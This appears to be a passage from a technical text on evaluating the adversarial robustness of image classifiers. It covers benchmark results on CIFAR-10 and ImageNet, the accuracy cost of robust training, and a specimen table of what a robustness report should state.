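Progress on the public rankings seems to have stalled. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The best ImageNet result below comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and is not in those rankings.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Training computation |
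|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues), first on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Over 10²¹ operations |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024, highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% | About 6 × 10²⁰ operations |

Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their CIFAR-10 network, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images. Training it would take about four months on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its score is about 30 points above the AutoAttack score of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

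MeanSparse, the method behind the 62.12% score, adds a component to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. One network with this component lost first place on CIFAR-10 after researchers designed an attack for it. According to RobustBench, a similar attack lowered another MeanSparse network from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet score may also be a few points too high. Because AutoAttack scores can be too high, RobustBench publishes the best known robust accuracy next to them and invites outsiders to submit better attacks. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack scores and so also ranks a MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10.

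Wang and colleagues got their result mainly through scale. Their network has a billion parameters, and they trained it on a set of more than a billion web images, with about 12 times the computation used for the previous best result. To limit the computation, they used small images and two-step attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step attacks at the end. In a trial on a smaller network, one-step attacks in the early stage gave the same robust accuracy as three-step attacks (52.5%) with half the computation. One-step training can therefore be useful if stronger attacks follow it.

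Scaling up is unlikely to bring CIFAR-10 scores close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from many training runs that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take around 10³⁰ operations. They suggest that one reason for the limit is that some attacked images no longer match their labels.

To check this, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the images looked ambiguous or clearly showed something else. Excluding those 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

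Three colleagues are a small and unusual sample, and images made to fool a very robust network may be more confusing to people than those made to fool a weaker one. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. The usual score probably understates how close the best networks are to human performance.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

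A report should give the accuracy on unaltered images next to the robust accuracy. Bunzel argues that it should also give an ordinary network's accuracy, so that readers can see how much accuracy the defence loses. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Part of the gap between these and robust networks comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. Where an exact match was available, the robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

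Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share $q$ of a system's inputs come from white-box attackers, and the owner can choose between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (99.5% on unaltered images and 0% under attack) and the leading robust one. Their error rates are equal when

$$0.5(1-q) + 100q = 6.32(1-q) + 26.29q$$

which gives $q \approx 7.3\%$. If fewer inputs than that are attacks, the robust network makes more mistakes overall. But if a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm, the robust network becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 0.8% of inputs. The owner of a photo album should probably choose the ordinary network, while the owner of a filter that people constantly try to evade may well prefer the robust one.

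### What a report must state

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to look for attacks that the tester missed. The example below fills in the details of the company's test, using invented figures. The classifier now includes a simple defence that rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Network trained with 10-step PGD at 8/255, preceded by the rounding step; no random components |
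| Test images | 1,000 chosen at random from the CIFAR-10 test set; list published |
| Attacker's knowledge and time | Architecture, weights, rounding step, training data and true labels; no deadline; no queries while computing the attack |
| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Allowed change | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, applied before rounding; all values stay between 0 and 1 |
| Attack A | APGD, cross-entropy loss, 100 steps, 5 random starts, automatic step size |
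| Attack B | APGD, targeted DLR loss, 9 target classes, 100 steps and 1 start for each |
| Adaptive changes | The forward pass includes the rounding; the backward pass treats it as the identity function (BPDA) |
| Local passes | At most 1.32 million forward and as many backward for A and B together |
| Check: one step | FGSM left 610 images, more than A or B |
| Check: convergence | Doubling the steps and the starts broke no further images |
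| Check: no gradient | Square Attack, with 5,000 tries per image, left 655 and broke none that had survived A and B |
| Check: larger budgets | Accuracy was 75% at 4/255, 14% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.0% |
| Robust accuracy | At most 52.0% on these images (A alone 56.0%, B alone 54.5%); sampling margin 3.1 points |
| Certified accuracy | 41.0%, by bound propagation through the rounding step and the network |
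| Released material | Code, weights and the altered images |

The row on adaptive changes deserves the most attention. If the tester had left it empty, the reader should suspect that the attack failed because rounding has no useful gradient. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of diverse, carefully tuned attacks to a "massive table" of similar ones.

They also ask testers to explain how they chose the settings, so readers can judge how hard the testers tried to break the model. If a model can reject suspicious inputs, the report should also show how often it rejects ordinary ones, because a model could get an excellent score by rejecting nearly everything.

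Releasing the code and weights saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Releasing the altered images also helps, because anyone with the model can then confirm each successful attack with one forward pass.

A complete table can still describe a bad test. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably pass every item on their own checklist, while some of the strongest would not.

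### What a good score does not cover

A robust accuracy applies to one norm and one budget. Wang and colleagues collected results for ImageNet networks trained only against ℓ∞ changes, which show how much the norm can matter. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels.

| Network | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
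| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The largest network did best under all three norms, so robustness carries over to some extent. But even that network lost about 24 points when the attacker switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 changes. Auto-ART describes a broader test by Dai and colleagues, who ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. When they counted the worst result over all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

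Robustness at one budget is also weak evidence of robustness at larger ones. In the specimen, accuracy falls from 52% to 14% when the budget doubles. A tester can publish results for several budgets, but at large ones it is less clear that the original label is still correct.

Attackers may also make changes that are not small in any norm. Rotating a photograph slightly can change almost every pixel by a lot, yet a person will still recognise the object. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing any defence that claims general robustness with rotations, shifts, random noise and common kinds of image damage. A tester can try a grid of rotations and shifts without using a gradient, so gradient masking can't interfere. The test shows how the model handles unfamiliar changes only if the designers haven't trained it on the ones being tested.

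A high score also doesn't mean the network is protected against attacks that don't go through the input at test time, such as poisoning the training data or overwriting the model's output.
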